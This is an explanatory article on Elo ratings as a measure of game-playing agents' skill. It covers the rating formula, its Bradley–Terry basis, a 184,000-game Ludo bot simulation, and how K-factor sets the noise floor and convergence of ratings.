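# Elo ratings as a measure of agent skill: how many games they need, and whether they separate strong from weak strategies

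## What is an Elo rating, and how does one game change it?

An Elo rating is a number that measures a player's strength relative to the other players in the same pool. The gap between two players' ratings predicts the average result of games between them. After each game, the rating of the player who did better than predicted goes up, and the other player's goes down. Chess federations publish Elo ratings for people, and computer scientists use them for agents, which are programs that play a game. An agent's strategy usually doesn't change while it is being rated, so its rating is an attempt to measure something fixed.

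The Elo rating is named after Arpad Elo, a chess master who taught physics at Marquette University in Milwaukee. *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (Elo, 1978) dates the project to 1959, when the president of the United States Chess Federation appointed a committee, chaired by Elo, to review the federation's ratings. The older American ratings were not based on probability theory, and Elo recalled that a player could win every game of a weekend tournament against weak opponents and still lose points (Babcock, 1982, *1982 Badger Chess Interview with Arpad Elo*). The federation switched to the new system in 1960, and the World Chess Federation, FIDE, followed in 1970. The first international list came out a year later, with Bobby Fischer on top at 2760 (FIDE, *Anniversary of Arpad Elo*).

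### The expected score

Let $R_A$ be a player's own rating and $R_B$ the opponent's. The player's expected score is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Some values:

| Rating gap | Expected score, higher-rated player | Expected score, lower-rated player | FIDE's official table, higher-rated player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
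| 100 | 0.640 | 0.360 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.760 | 0.240 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.92 |

The last column comes from FIDE's current regulations (2023), which prescribe a lookup table instead of a formula. Elo assumed that a player's performances follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve around an average, and built the original table on that assumption. The formula above uses the logistic curve, which is easier to handle and has almost the same shape. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* calls it a close approximation to the tables, and the two differ visibly only at large rating gaps. Software that rates agents generally uses the logistic formula.

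An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it is not quite the chance of winning. A score of 0.76 could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins and 48 draws.

### The update

When the game ends, the player has an actual score $S_A$ of 1, 0.5 or 0, and the new rating is

$$R_A^{\text{new}} = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

The constant K, called the K-factor, sets how many points a rating changes for a given difference between the actual and expected score. No single game can change a rating by more than K.

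Suppose agent A, rated 1500, plays agent B, rated 1700, with K = 32. A's expected score is 0.240. If A wins, it scores 1 − 0.240 = 0.760 more than expected, so it gains 32 × 0.760 = 24.3 points and B loses 24.3. The ratings become 1524.3 and 1675.7. If A had lost, it would have dropped only 7.7 points, because it was expected to lose. A draw would have gained it 8.3 points. If they play again after A's win, the gap is 151 points and A's expected score is 0.295, so a second win would gain A only 22.6 points.

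If the 200-point gap is correct and there are no draws, A gains 24.3 points in each of the 24% of games it wins and drops 7.7 in each of the 76% it loses, so its average change is zero. If A is better than its rating, it wins more often than that, and its rating drifts upward until the gains and losses cancel. The agent's true rating is the level at which they cancel against every opponent, if a single such level exists.

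Elo's own version of the update added up the differences between actual and expected scores over a whole tournament before multiplying by K, which suited people calculating by hand. Elo gave a working range of 10 to 32 for K. FIDE used the low end because its events were long and its masters' form was steady. The American federation used the high end because most of its events were short weekend tournaments among players of very uneven proficiency. A high K gives recent games more weight. According to FIDE's commentary, a rating "turns over" in about 75 games at K = 10 and about 30 games at K = 25.

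### What the number does and does not mean

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 to every rating in a pool changes none of the predictions. Elo openly acknowledged this. He kept the traditional 2000 mark for a strong club player, and the four-digit numbers, to avoid confusing players. Extra "ballast" points kept beginners' ratings away from zero.

People who rate agents are also free to choose the scale's reference point. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for rating language models on ten games, sets the weakest model to 0 in each leaderboard snapshot. The card-game project *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) sets the average of its pool to 1200. A rating of 1400 on one list therefore can't be compared with 1400 on another unless the two lists share players or some other anchor.

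If both players have the same K, the winner gains as many points as the loser loses, so the pool's total doesn't change. In a closed pool where every agent starts at 1200 and has the same K, the average therefore stays at 1200, however well or badly the agents play. The total can change when players have different K values. FIDE gives a newcomer K = 40 and an established player above 2400 K = 10, so a newcomer who beats such a player gains four times what the other loses, and the total rises. Any system in which K shrinks with experience can change the total in this way.

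A player's rating can also change without any change in skill. In an example from Unity's *ELO Rating System*, part of the manual for its machine-learning toolkit, two equally skilled tennis agents both start at 1200. With K = 16, the winner goes to 1208 and the loser to 1192. This 16-point gap is due to luck, so the manual is wrong to conclude that the winner is now "a little bit better".

### The model behind the formula

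The expected-score formula is a disguised form of the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use for paired comparisons of all kinds. Wise (2021), in *Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games*, lays out the connection. Give each player a positive strength $\gamma$ and assume that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_A + \gamma_B}$$

A player who wins 75% of games against another has three times the strength. Line up players so that each beats the one before 75% of the time, and the strengths run 1, 3, 9, 27. Logarithms turn those ratios into equal steps, and a rating is just such a logarithm: put $\gamma = 10^{R/400}$ and the Elo formula comes back, with each 75% step worth about 191 points. In natural logarithms the same formula reads

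$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)/s}}, \qquad s = \frac{400}{\ln 10} \approx 174$$

The scale constant $s$ converts rating points into log-odds, so an extra 174 points multiplies the odds of winning by 2.72 and an extra 400 points multiplies them by ten.

This is a strong assumption. If A beats B three times out of four, and B beats C three times out of four, the model implies that A beats C nine times out of ten. Real strategies may not fit this pattern, and they cannot fit it if they beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors.

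The model also explains where the update rule comes from. Under Bradley–Terry, the likelihood of a set of ratings is the probability they give to the results that actually occurred, and good ratings make it high. For a single game with result $S$ and expected score $E$, its logarithm is

$$\ell = S \ln E + (1 - S)\ln(1 - E)$$

Now raise A's rating slightly. E grows at the rate $E(1-E)/s$, so the log-likelihood changes at the rate

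$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial R_A} = \left(\frac{S}{E} - \frac{1-S}{1-E}\right)\frac{E(1-E)}{s} = \frac{S - E}{s}$$

The other factors cancel, so the gradient is $(S - E)/s$, the surprise divided by a constant. A gradient ascent step of size $K \times s$ therefore changes A's rating by $K(S - E)$, which is the Elo update. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

*Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) derives the update this way. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, adds that the match is exact only for the logistic curve. With Elo's original normal curve, an extra factor remains, so the update is only an approximate uphill step. Olesker-Taylor (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, describes Elo as stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size,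 which is the same procedure with the sign reversed. It is stochastic because each update estimates the uphill direction from a single game. That estimate is noisy, and K sets how far the ratings move in response to it.

### Online Elo and batch fits

Online Elo updates ratings after each game and stores only the current ratings. A batch fit stores every result and finds the set of ratings that makes the whole record most likely. Both use the same model, for which *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) proposes the joint name Bradley–Terry–Élő. The paper traces the separation between the two methods to history. Statisticians mainly wanted a ranking from a finished set of comparisons, while chess ratings had to be easy to update as new results came in. Elo did all of FIDE's calculations himself on a desk calculator until 1980.

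Online Elo ratings depend on the order of the games. For example, agents A and B might both start at 1500, with K = 32, and each win one of two games against the other. If A wins first, it rises to 1516, then loses 17.5 points in the second game because it was the slight favourite, and finishes at 1498.5. If A loses first, it finishes at 1501.5. A batch fit of the same two games rates the agents equal in either order.

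Three points hardly matter, but the effect builds up over a long series in a mixed pool. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), which runs a tournament of negotiating language models, reports that its online ratings "depend slightly on run order" and bases no statistical test on them. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), which rates language-model agents at chess with K = 32, shuffles the same 300 games into 1,000 random orders and averages the final ratings.

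Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, started with online Elo and later switched to a batch Bradley–Terry fit. Visitors to the site compare answers from two language models and vote, and each vote counts as a game. The online ratings varied considerably, so the operators tried tuning K and then settled on averaging over 1,000 shuffles of the games. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced the switch to Bradley–Terry in December of that year. Arena says it switched because it has the full history of games and because most of the models never change, so recent games don't need more weight. The average ratings barely moved and the order stayed almost the same, but the uncertainty estimates improved because the intervals from shuffling had been too wide.

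In a later post on extensions of the method, Arena says the online score never converges, which is both a benefit and a drawback. The score can track a player whose skill changes, but the batch fit works better when skill is fixed, and it converges to the true ratings if they exist.

A batch fit has no finite best rating for an agent that has won every game, because a higher rating always fits the results slightly better. FIDE's conversion table assigns a perfect score a notional 800-point rating difference. Statisticians usually add a small penalty on extreme ratings.

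It is also unsafe to update an Elo rating in one step over a large batch of games. Wise gives the example of an agent that starts at 1250, plays opponents also rated 1250, and wins 65% of the time. Its rating should be about 1358. The classic tournament formula, with a K of 116, gives 8210 when applied once to 400 games, because it multiplies K by the difference between actual and expected wins over all 400, even though the first few dozen games are enough to close the rating gap.

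### Where agents get ratings

Elo entered machine learning largely through self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. According to Unity's manual, reward is a poor measure of progress in self-play because it depends on the skill of the opponent, which is also improving. A rating can show that progress. *Alpha-Kitten* uses ratings to compare saved versions of agents from different training recipes. In *Size Scaling in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained copies of the AlphaZero program with neural networks of different sizes on three board games and matched every agent against every other. They found that the rating rose with the logarithm of network size. The trend held, with a slight flattening for the largest networks, when they repeated the analysis with a method that does not assume the logistic curve. This gives some support for the Elo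 model in games of that kind.

Elo ratings also come from tournaments of hand-written bots and from public ladders, where an agent plays whoever is online. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that played 1,147 rated games in two months on the ladder of a real-time strategy game and came first in all ten weekly standings. Arenas for language models are the newest setting. Plomecka and colleagues describe one that Google DeepMind and Kaggle run, with games from chess to poker.

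Elo designed his ratings for chess players, who learn, age and have bad weeks, and he described K as a sort of "player development coefficient" that lets the rating keep up with such changes. A frozen program's skill doesn't change, but its rating still moves because its results vary. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) reports on a fixed agent that played Pokémon battles on a public ladder from two new accounts. One account climbed from 1000 to a peak of 1492 and soon fell back, and both kept returning to a band between 1350 and 1400.

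Some agents that seem fixed can change. Companies can alter a hosted language model without notice, so Arena rates dated versions separately where it can. It had earlier rated two versions of GPT-4 as one model, but when rated separately they were 49 points apart.

Games between programs can also take very little computation. Elo wanted at least thirty games for a reasonably confident rating, and estimated that a modern master plays 60 to 100 games a year against other masters. The evaluation in *Alpha-Kitten* used 1,326,300 games. Language models are the exception because each move takes much more computation, so *OpaqueToolsBench* stopped at 300 games. Finally, a new agent has no record of past games. Wise notes that chess has a large literature on how much human performance varies, but that the variability of a newly trained system is completely unknown.

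### Three meanings of "stable"

Researchers often report that ratings became stable after some number of games, and they do not all mean the same thing.

Some papers say ratings have stabilised when the curve looks flat. *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System* (2025) plots the ratings of seven Ludo bots and reports that the ratings begin to stabilise after about 5,000 games. *Adapting Skill Ratings to Luck-Based Hidden-Information Games* (2025) gives the same figure for a set of fixed card-game strategies. This judgement is made by eye and depends on the axes, because a fluctuation of twenty points is hard to see on a chart that covers more than a thousand.

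A statistician is more likely to say that a rating has converged when its average error has gone. If the whole tournament were rerun many times, an agent's rating averaged across the runs would begin near the arbitrary starting number and later reach the agent's true rating. Szczecinski simulated this with 30 players and 200 reruns. With K averaging 20, the average reaches the true rating after 70 to 104 of a player's own games, by the rule of thumb. The rating in any single run still scatters around the average after that, and a real tournament provides only one run.

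A leaderboard usually needs the order of the agents to have stopped changing. If two agents are far apart, the stronger one may move ahead for good before either rating has settled. If they are nearly equal, online Elo will keep swapping them however many games they play. Szczecinski found gaps of less than 20 points between neighbours in the top twenty of FIDE's March 2026 list, and concluded that nobody could confidently say who was best. Plomecka and colleagues schedule games according to how certain the order is. Their system estimates the confidence in each pair's order, and starts to reduce the pair's remaining games only when that confidence passes 95%.

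## What happened when seven fixed strategies played 184,000 games of Ludo?

The figure of 5,000 games for Ludo bots comes from *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System*, which Maitra and co-authors published in December 2025. Besides rating human players, they simulated 184,000 games among seven bots with fixed strategies. These conditions are close to ideal for Elo ratings, because there are many games and the strategies range from careful planning to deliberate losing.

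### Ludo with three dice

In ordinary Ludo, each player races four tokens around a board by rolling a die, and a token that lands on an opponent's token sends it back to the start. *Skill Dominance Analysis* (Banerjee and Mukherjee, 2024) describes a version for two players and three dice. All tokens can move from the first turn, so nobody has to wait for a six. One player rolls the three dice, picks one and moves any of their tokens by that many squares. The opponent does the same with one of the other two dice, and the player who rolled uses the last one. The opponent rolls on the next turn.

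The game ends after 16, 20 or 24 turns, and the player with more points wins. A token earns a point for every square it travels and 56 more for reaching home, which is 56 squares from its start. A captured token loses its points. Two tokens of the same colour on one square are safe from capture. A player gets an extra turn for rolling a six, capturing a token or getting a token home.

Taking a high die therefore helps a player in two ways, by moving their own token further and by leaving lower dice for the opponent. Maitra and co-authors do not say how many turns their simulated games lasted.

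### The seven strategies

Three of the bots follow short lists of rules:

- **Naive** moves its first token by the first available die. If that is illegal, it tries the next token. It ignores the opponent.
- **Aggressive** brings a token home if it can. Failing that, it captures, then looks for a move to a safe square, and otherwise advances its first active token by the highest die.
- **Responsible Pair** also puts getting home and capturing first, but it is more cautious about the rest. It moves its tokens alternately in pairs until all of them have reached square 27, around the opponent's starting square, and only then goes on. It uses its last two tokens to chase opposing tokens, and it hurries its most valuable token along when the opponent is about to bring one home.

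Three others play out the rest of the game in simulation before they move, and the last one doesn't think at all:

- **Full Information** considers every combination of die and token, at most 12. It simulates the rest of the game 100 times for each and plays the move with the highest share of wins.
- **Limited Information** does the same for the first available die only, so it has at most four moves to compare.
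- **Defeat Seeking** is Full Information in reverse: it plays the move with the lowest share of wins.
- **Random** picks a die and a token at random from the legal moves.

### The design and the final ratings

Maitra and co-authors paired the bots at random. K was 60 for a bot's first five games, 30 for its next five and 16 after that. They chose this schedule at random from several that had done about equally well on games between people. The human players started at 1000, and the bots probably did too, since their seven final ratings add up to 7,004.

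If the random pairings were even, each bot played about 52,600 games, or roughly 8,800 against each opponent. The final ratings fell into four tiers. The expected scores below come from applying the Elo formula to each tier's average rating.

| Tier | Final ratings | Expected score against the next tier down |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Responsible Pair 1393, Aggressive 1391, Full Information 1385 | 0.90 |
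| Middle | Naive 1007, Limited Information 993 | 0.79 |
| Random play | Random 775 | 0.98 |
| Deliberate losing | Defeat Seeking 60 | – |

The top tier is rated about 1,330 points above Defeat Seeking, which implies that a top-tier bot would lose to it about once in 2,100 games. Defeat Seeking settled close to zero, which the paper takes as a sign that the system penalises consistently poor decisions. Its distance from the other bots supports that, but its closeness to zero only reflects where the ratings started.

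The gap between the top two tiers probably owes more to the choice of dice than to the amount of calculation. The paper describes the three strongest bots as the more sophisticated ones, but all three can also choose which die to use, and that difference fits the tiers at least as well. Full Information and Limited Information run the same kind of simulation and differ only in whether they can choose a die, and their ratings are 392 points apart. Naive and Limited Information both have to use the first available die, and they finished 14 points apart, although Limited Information simulates up to 400 games per move and Naive simulates none.

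More surprisingly, Full Information did no better than two short lists of rules. One likely reason is that 100 simulated games per move give a noisy estimate of the chance of winning. The standard error is up to five percentage points, so the bot can't reliably tell a good move from a slightly better one. Backgammon programs use the same technique, known as a rollout, and commonly play 1,296 games per position. The estimates also depend on how well both sides play in the simulated games, and the paper's description of the bots doesn't specify how they choose their moves there.

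### The same bots head to head

Banerjee and Mukherjee, who also co-wrote the Elo paper, had already played three of these strategies against one another. They give a standard error of half a percentage point for the win rates, which corresponds to about 10,000 games per pairing. Their version of Responsible Pair ranks a few moves in a slightly different order. The table compares their results with the expected scores from the final Elo ratings.

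| Pairing (first-named bot moves first) | Expected score from the ratings | Wins, 16 turns | Wins, 20 turns | Wins, 24 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive against Naive | 0.90 | 97.1% | 98.2% | 98.9% |
| Responsible Pair against Naive | 0.90 | 83.6% | 85.0% | 84.1% |
| Aggressive against Responsible Pair | 0.50 | 44.4% | 50.1% | 59.0% |

The final ratings put Aggressive and Responsible Pair each close to 385 points above Naive, so one would expect them to do equally well against it. In the direct games, Aggressive beat Naive about 98% of the time and Responsible Pair about 84%. Under the Elo formula, those results correspond to gaps of about 680 and 290 points. Each bot has only one rating for six opponents, so the rating can be about right on average and still be well off for a particular pairing.

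In the bottom row, Aggressive does worse than Responsible Pair in short games and better in long ones. Banerjee and Mukherjee also looked for Nash equilibria, pairs of strategies where neither player gains by switching alone. With 16 turns, the only exact equilibrium has both players using Responsible Pair; with 20 or 24 turns, it has both using Aggressive. The final ratings of 1391 and 1393 are therefore a near-tie at one unstated game length, and a longer game could well have separated the two strategies.

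### How well the ratings predicted results

Maitra and co-authors checked their ratings with a logistic regression, which estimates Player 1's chance of winning from the rating difference. Each extra rating point raised the log-odds of a win by 0.0056. The Elo formula implies a slope of $1/s \approx 0.00576$, where $s$ is the scale constant, so the fitted slope is about 3% too shallow. This hardly matters in practice, since for a gap of 390 points the fitted slope gives an expected score of 0.899 and the Elo slope gives 0.904.

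The regression also has an intercept of −0.13, so Player 1 wins about 47% of games between equally rated bots. The Elo formula has no term for who moves first. Banerjee and Mukherjee also found that the first player won slightly less than half of games, between 48.1% and 49.8%, when a bot played a copy of itself. Draws may account for part of that shortfall from 50%.

The match between the two slopes looks like good evidence for the Elo model, but most of it is built in. Suppose the ratings came from a batch fit to the same games. In such a fit, each bot's actual scores add up to its expected scores, so the sum of $S - E$ over its games is zero. Now multiply each bot's sum by its rating and add the results for all seven bots. Each game enters once for A and once, with the opposite sign, for B, which gives

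$$\sum_{\text{games}} (S - E)(R_A - R_B) = 0$$

A logistic regression without an intercept uses this same condition to find its slope, so the slope would be 0.00576 even if the Bradley–Terry model fitted the bots' results badly. A small difference from that value is expected here, because online ratings only approximate a batch fit and this regression had an intercept. A slope near the theoretical one suggests that the ratings had spread out about as far as the results warranted. It can't show that one number per bot is enough to describe every pairing, and the direct results against Naive suggest that it isn't.

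The authors also report an F1 score of 0.87 for the regression's predictions. F1 combines two proportions. Precision is the share of predicted Player 1 wins that were in fact wins. Recall is the share of Player 1's actual wins that the model predicted. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose Player 1 wins 500 of 1,000 games, and the model also predicts 500 Player 1 wins, of which 435 are correct. Precision, recall and F1 are then all 0.87, compared with 1 for a perfect predictor.

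The authors attribute the F1 of 0.87 to the bots' consistent decisions, but it also depends on which bots are in the pool. If the final ratings were exactly right and all 21 pairings were equally common, picking the higher-rated bot to win would be correct in about 85% of games. That would drop to about 80% without Defeat Seeking, whose results are nearly all easy to predict, and to 51% among the three strongest bots. A high F1 in this experiment mostly reflects how unequal the bots are, and it gives little information about whether the ratings can separate similar ones.

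### The authors' claims, and what the design leaves open

Maitra and co-authors conclude from the rating curves that the ratings begin to stabilise after about 5,000 games and that the strong strategies stay clearly separated from the weak ones. They also conclude that the changing K speeds up convergence, because it allows large updates early on, when little is known about a bot, and smaller ones later.

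The claim about separation has the best support. The top tier finished almost 400 points above the middle one, far more than a few lucky games could produce at K = 16. Aggressive and Responsible Pair also beat Naive by wide margins in Banerjee and Mukherjee's direct games, which don't use ratings. The other two claims are harder to assess.

It isn't clear whether the 5,000 counts all games in the simulation or only a bot's own. Szczecinski notes that when M players take part in a tournament with one game at a time, each plays once every M/2 games on average, which is every 3.5 games for seven bots. If the 5,000 counts all games, each bot had played only about 1,430 when the curves flattened. If it counts a bot's own games, the simulation had run about 17,500 in total by then. Even 1,430 is far more than the 70 to 104 games per player after which the average ratings in Szczecinski's simulation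 leveled off.

The paper gives one final rating per bot, with no margin of error, so it doesn't show how much the ratings would change if someone ran the whole simulation again. The top three bots are within eight points of one another. If Full Information had won one more game against Responsible Pair, it would have gained 8.2 points and Responsible Pair would have lost 8.2, which is enough to swap first and third place.

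This problem remains even when ratings predict winners well. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* treats its ratings as purely descriptive, although they correctly predicted the winner in 90.0% of the games used to compute them. A repeat of the Ludo simulation would almost certainly keep the strong bots above Naive, but it could easily reorder the top three. A single run without error bars can't show how large a rating gap, somewhere between eight and 400 points, has to be before it is good evidence of a difference in skill.

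Finally, the paper includes no run with a constant K on the same games, so there is no baseline for its schedule. K fell to 16 after a bot's tenth game and stayed there for the rest of its roughly 52,600 games. On either reading of the 5,000, the curves flattened more than a thousand games after K had stopped changing. The large early steps may still have helped the ratings approach their final values sooner. Replaying the same results in the same order with K at 16 from the first game would show how many games those steps saved, if any.

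## Does a rating with a constant K ever stop moving?

A rating with a constant K keeps moving for as long as the agent plays. The Ludo bots never changed, but their ratings were still moving when the simulation stopped. At K = 16, a win over an equally rated bot adds 8 points, whether it comes in the eleventh game or the fifty-thousandth, so even a rating that is exactly right will usually be wrong after the next game.

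The rating keeps moving, but the range it varies over settles. Luck pushes the rating away from its proper level, and the updates tend to correct errors, which pulls it back. After enough games these two effects balance, and the rating then spends a fixed share of its time at each distance from its long-run average. This pattern is called an equilibrium (or stationary) distribution. Its width is the noise floor, the random spread that remains however many games the agent plays.

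### How far a rating wanders

If an agent's rating is $e$ points too high and it plays correctly rated opponents of about its own strength, the rating tends to fall back toward the correct value. When players are nearly equal, each extra rating point raises the expected score by $E(1-E)/s = 1/(4s)$. The agent's expected score is therefore $e/(4s)$ higher than its actual average, so its rating drops by an average of $Ke/(4s)$ per game. At K = 32, this removes 4.6% of the error each game.

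Luck acts at the same time. The agent's real expected score is about 0.5, but its actual score is 1 or 0, so each game also moves the rating by K/2 up or down. Such a step has a variance (average squared size) of $K^2/4$. Putting the pull and the luck together, the error after the game is

$$e' = \left(1 - \frac{K}{4s}\right)e + K\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \pm\tfrac{1}{2}$$

Now let $V$ be the variance of the error across many reruns of the same tournament. Multiplying the error by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, and the new luck is independent of the old error, so the variances add:

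$$V' = \left(1 - \frac{K}{4s}\right)^2 V + \frac{K^2}{4}$$

In equilibrium the variance no longer changes, so $V' = V$ and

$$V = \frac{K^2/4}{K/(2s) - K^2/(16s^2)} \approx \frac{sK}{2}$$

The approximation drops the second term in the denominator, which at K = 32 is only 2.3% of the first.

The result changes little if the opponents are unequal. In a lopsided pairing the pull is weaker and game outcomes vary less, but the pull and the variance of the outcomes are both proportional to $E(1-E)$, so that factor cancels. Errors in the opponents' ratings add only a small correction. Draws matter more, because if half of the games between equals are drawn, the variance of the luck halves and the standard deviation falls by about 30%.

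| K | Long-run variance, sK/2 | Standard deviation | Rating stays within this distance 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 870 | 29 points | 58 points |
| 16 | 1,392 | 37 points | 73 points |
| 32 | 2,784 | 53 points | 103 points |
| 60 | 5,220 | 72 points | 142 points |

The last column assumes a bell-shaped distribution. The standard deviation grows with the square root of K, so halving the standard deviation requires dividing K by four.

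Szczecinski compared this formula with the simulated league of 30 players. At K = 60 the simulated variance was 5,807, 11% above the prediction, so the standard deviation was 76 points instead of the predicted 72. Part of the difference comes from the terms the formula drops. In *Stochastic analysis of the Elo rating algorithm in round-robin tournaments*, Zanco, Szczecinski and colleagues (2022) derive a fuller formula that gives a variance of about 5,450 for this league.

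For an average K of 20, the simulated variance was 1,762 and the prediction was 1,740. The two should differ more, because Szczecinski picked K at random from 10, 20 and 30 for each game. The pull depends on the average of K but the luck depends on the average of K², so by the derivation above this mixture should have a variance of about 2,030. The formula is still a good guide, since the simulated standard deviation was 42 points and the derivation gives 45.

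If it holds for the Ludo bots, each final rating is a single value from a range about 146 points wide, and the eight-point gap between the first and third bots depends mostly on when the simulation stopped.

### What is proved about the equilibrium

The derivation above replaces the logistic curve with a straight line. The exact process is harder to analyse, and most of the theorems about it are recent. According to *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (Cortez and Tossounian, 2026), David Aldous was the first to prove, in 2017, that an equilibrium distribution exists for pools of any size and that the ratings approach it. Cortez and Tossounian prove that this distribution is unique and that the ratings approach it exponentially fast. They assume fixed skills, uniformly random pairings, and results that follow the expected-score formula exactly. K must also be below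 4s (about 695 on the usual scale), as it is in every rating system used in practice.

The main idea of their proof is to compare two copies of the league that have different starting ratings but the same pairings and results. If the gap between A and B is larger in one copy, A gains fewer points for a win there and loses more for a defeat, so the two gaps move closer together. The copies never drift apart, and the difference between them vanishes in the long run. The starting ratings therefore stop mattering, but the luck in the results, which both copies share, keeps moving the ratings.

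Cortez and Tossounian also prove that the equilibrium distribution covers every possible set of ratings with the right total. So, given unlimited time, the weakest agent would at some point have the highest rating. For a gap as large as the one between the best Ludo bots and Defeat Seeking, this would take longer than a human lifetime.

Their other main theorem concerns the distance between an agent's rating and its true rating. Averaged over the $N$ players in the pool, and for small enough K, it is at most a constant times the square root of K:

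$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |X_i - \rho_i|\right] \le C\sqrt{K}$$

Here $X_i$ is player $i$'s rating in equilibrium and $\rho_i$ is its true rating. This agrees with the noise floor of $\sqrt{sK/2}$. In their two-player simulations, the error closely followed the square-root curve when K was small and rose faster, roughly in proportion to K, when K was large.

An agent's long-run average rating differs slightly from its true rating. Suppose A is truly 200 points stronger than B and should score 0.76. The expected-score curve flattens as the gap grows, so a measured gap below 200 lowers the prediction by more than a gap the same distance above 200 raises it. If the gap averaged exactly 200, the average prediction would be less than 0.76 and A would keep doing better than predicted. The gap would then widen until the predictions averaged 0.76, which happens when the average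 gap is slightly above 200.

Cortez and Tossounian's simulations show this pattern, with the stronger player overrated and the weaker one underrated, but the simulations needed a K equivalent to about 350 on the usual scale to make the effect easy to see. Expanding the logistic curve to second order gives an excess of about $(2p-1)K/2$ in the rating gap, where $p$ is the stronger player's true expected score. For a 200-point gap and K = 16, the excess is about 4 points, far less than the noise.

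Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti prove a general limit on the bias, for a variant of Elo that caps the ratings. In words, the squared bias, averaged over the players, is at most proportional to K. It can be larger if the true ratings are far apart or if the schedule connects the players poorly. In symbols,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{E}[X_i] - \rho_i\right)^2 \le \frac{4e^{4M}}{\lambda n}\cdot\frac{K}{s}$$

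where $n$ is the number of players, the ratings are in units of $s$, $M$ is the cap, and $\lambda$ measures how quickly information spreads through the schedule. A similar bound, with $3e^{2M}$ in place of $4e^{4M}$, holds for the variance. These bounds guarantee that both errors vanish as K goes to zero, but they are much too loose to serve as estimates. With K = 16, a large pool, equally likely pairings and a cap of 174 points either side of the average, the limit on the typical bias comes to about 550 points.

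The average prediction has no such bias in the uncapped system. Both papers show that in equilibrium an agent's predicted score, averaged over its opponents, equals its real expected score. If the two differed, the agent would gain or lose points on average, so its rating would still be drifting.

### Steps that are too large

How much the noise floor matters depends on how much the agents differ in skill. Everyone starts a tournament with the same rating, so the initial error comes entirely from ignoring those differences. Updates replace this error with noise, and if K is large enough, the noise is larger than the original error. Zanco and colleagues derive the condition for this, which is roughly that $sK/2$ exceeds the variance of the true ratings when agents are close in strength. In a pool whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 50 points, any K above about 28 leaves the ratings,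 on average, further from the truth than if nobody had updated them.

They checked their theory on ten seasons of Italian volleyball, using three step sizes that correspond to K of about 17, 151 and 433. With K at 17, the ratings had not caught up with the teams' strengths by the end of the season, but with K at 151 they had. With K at 433, the limit according to the theory, the ratings were little or no better than the starting ratings.

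When a system updates ratings in batches, large steps can cause errors that later batches never correct. Wise's runaway rating of 8210 came from a single update over 400 games. *The self-justifying Elo rating system* (Langholf, 2018) gives an example in which the errors persist over repeated batches. Two players start with equal ratings and meet in batches of five games. The first player wins every batch 3–2, so luck plays no part. The correct ratings are 35 points above and below the average, and K is 174 on the usual scale.

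After the first batch the first player is rated 87 points above the average, which is too high. The next 3–2 win is therefore below the predicted score, and because the update counts the shortfall five times, the rating drops to 27 below the average. The same result is then well above the predicted score, so the rating rises to 127 above, then falls to 57 below and rises to 167 above. Eventually it alternates forever between about 182 above and 70 below. Close to the correct rating, each batch turns an error into one of the opposite sign that is 1.4 times as large, so the rating can't settle there.

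An ordinary K can produce the same effect if the batches are big enough. For two evenly matched agents at K = 32, the effect begins at about 22 games per batch. Updating the ratings after every game avoids it.

When games are rated in batches, a win can also lower a player's final rating. In another of Langholf's examples, again at K = 174, a player wins one game, then loses a batch of three and finishes 294 points below the average. Without the win, the player would have finished 261 below. The early win raised the player's expected score in all three later games, so each loss took away more points.

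Langholf's solution is to find a set of final ratings such that applying the update formula to all the results, using those ratings, gives the same ratings back. Exactly one such set exists for any record of games, and the order of the games doesn't affect it. Mathematically, this is a batch fit with a mild penalty on extreme ratings.

### The same games in another order

Game-by-game updates avoid the jumping, but the final rating still depends on the order of the games. Each game pulls the rating towards its proper level, which also shrinks the effect of every earlier result. At K = 32, a game between near-equals leaves 95.4% of that effect, and 50 such games leave about 9%. The final rating therefore mostly reflects the last few dozen games, and shuffling the order changes which games those are.

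If fixed agents have played many games, replaying those games in different random orders should therefore give final ratings that vary by about as much as the noise floor. *HumorRank* (2026), a leaderboard of how well language models write humour, measured this variation. Across the random orders, the final ratings had a standard deviation of 29.5 points on average and 37.5 for the least stable model, similar to the values in the table above for K of 10 and 16.

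The effect grows with K. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) computed Elo ratings for 9,789 items and measured how often they ordered a pair the same way as human ratings did. Over ten shuffles, the standard deviation of this agreement was 0.009 percentage points at K = 8 and 0.060 at K = 128. Both are small because the measure averages over 45 million pairs, so the errors of individual items largely cancel. Halving the scale had exactly the same effect as doubling K, because the algorithm's behaviour depends only on the ratio of K to the scale.

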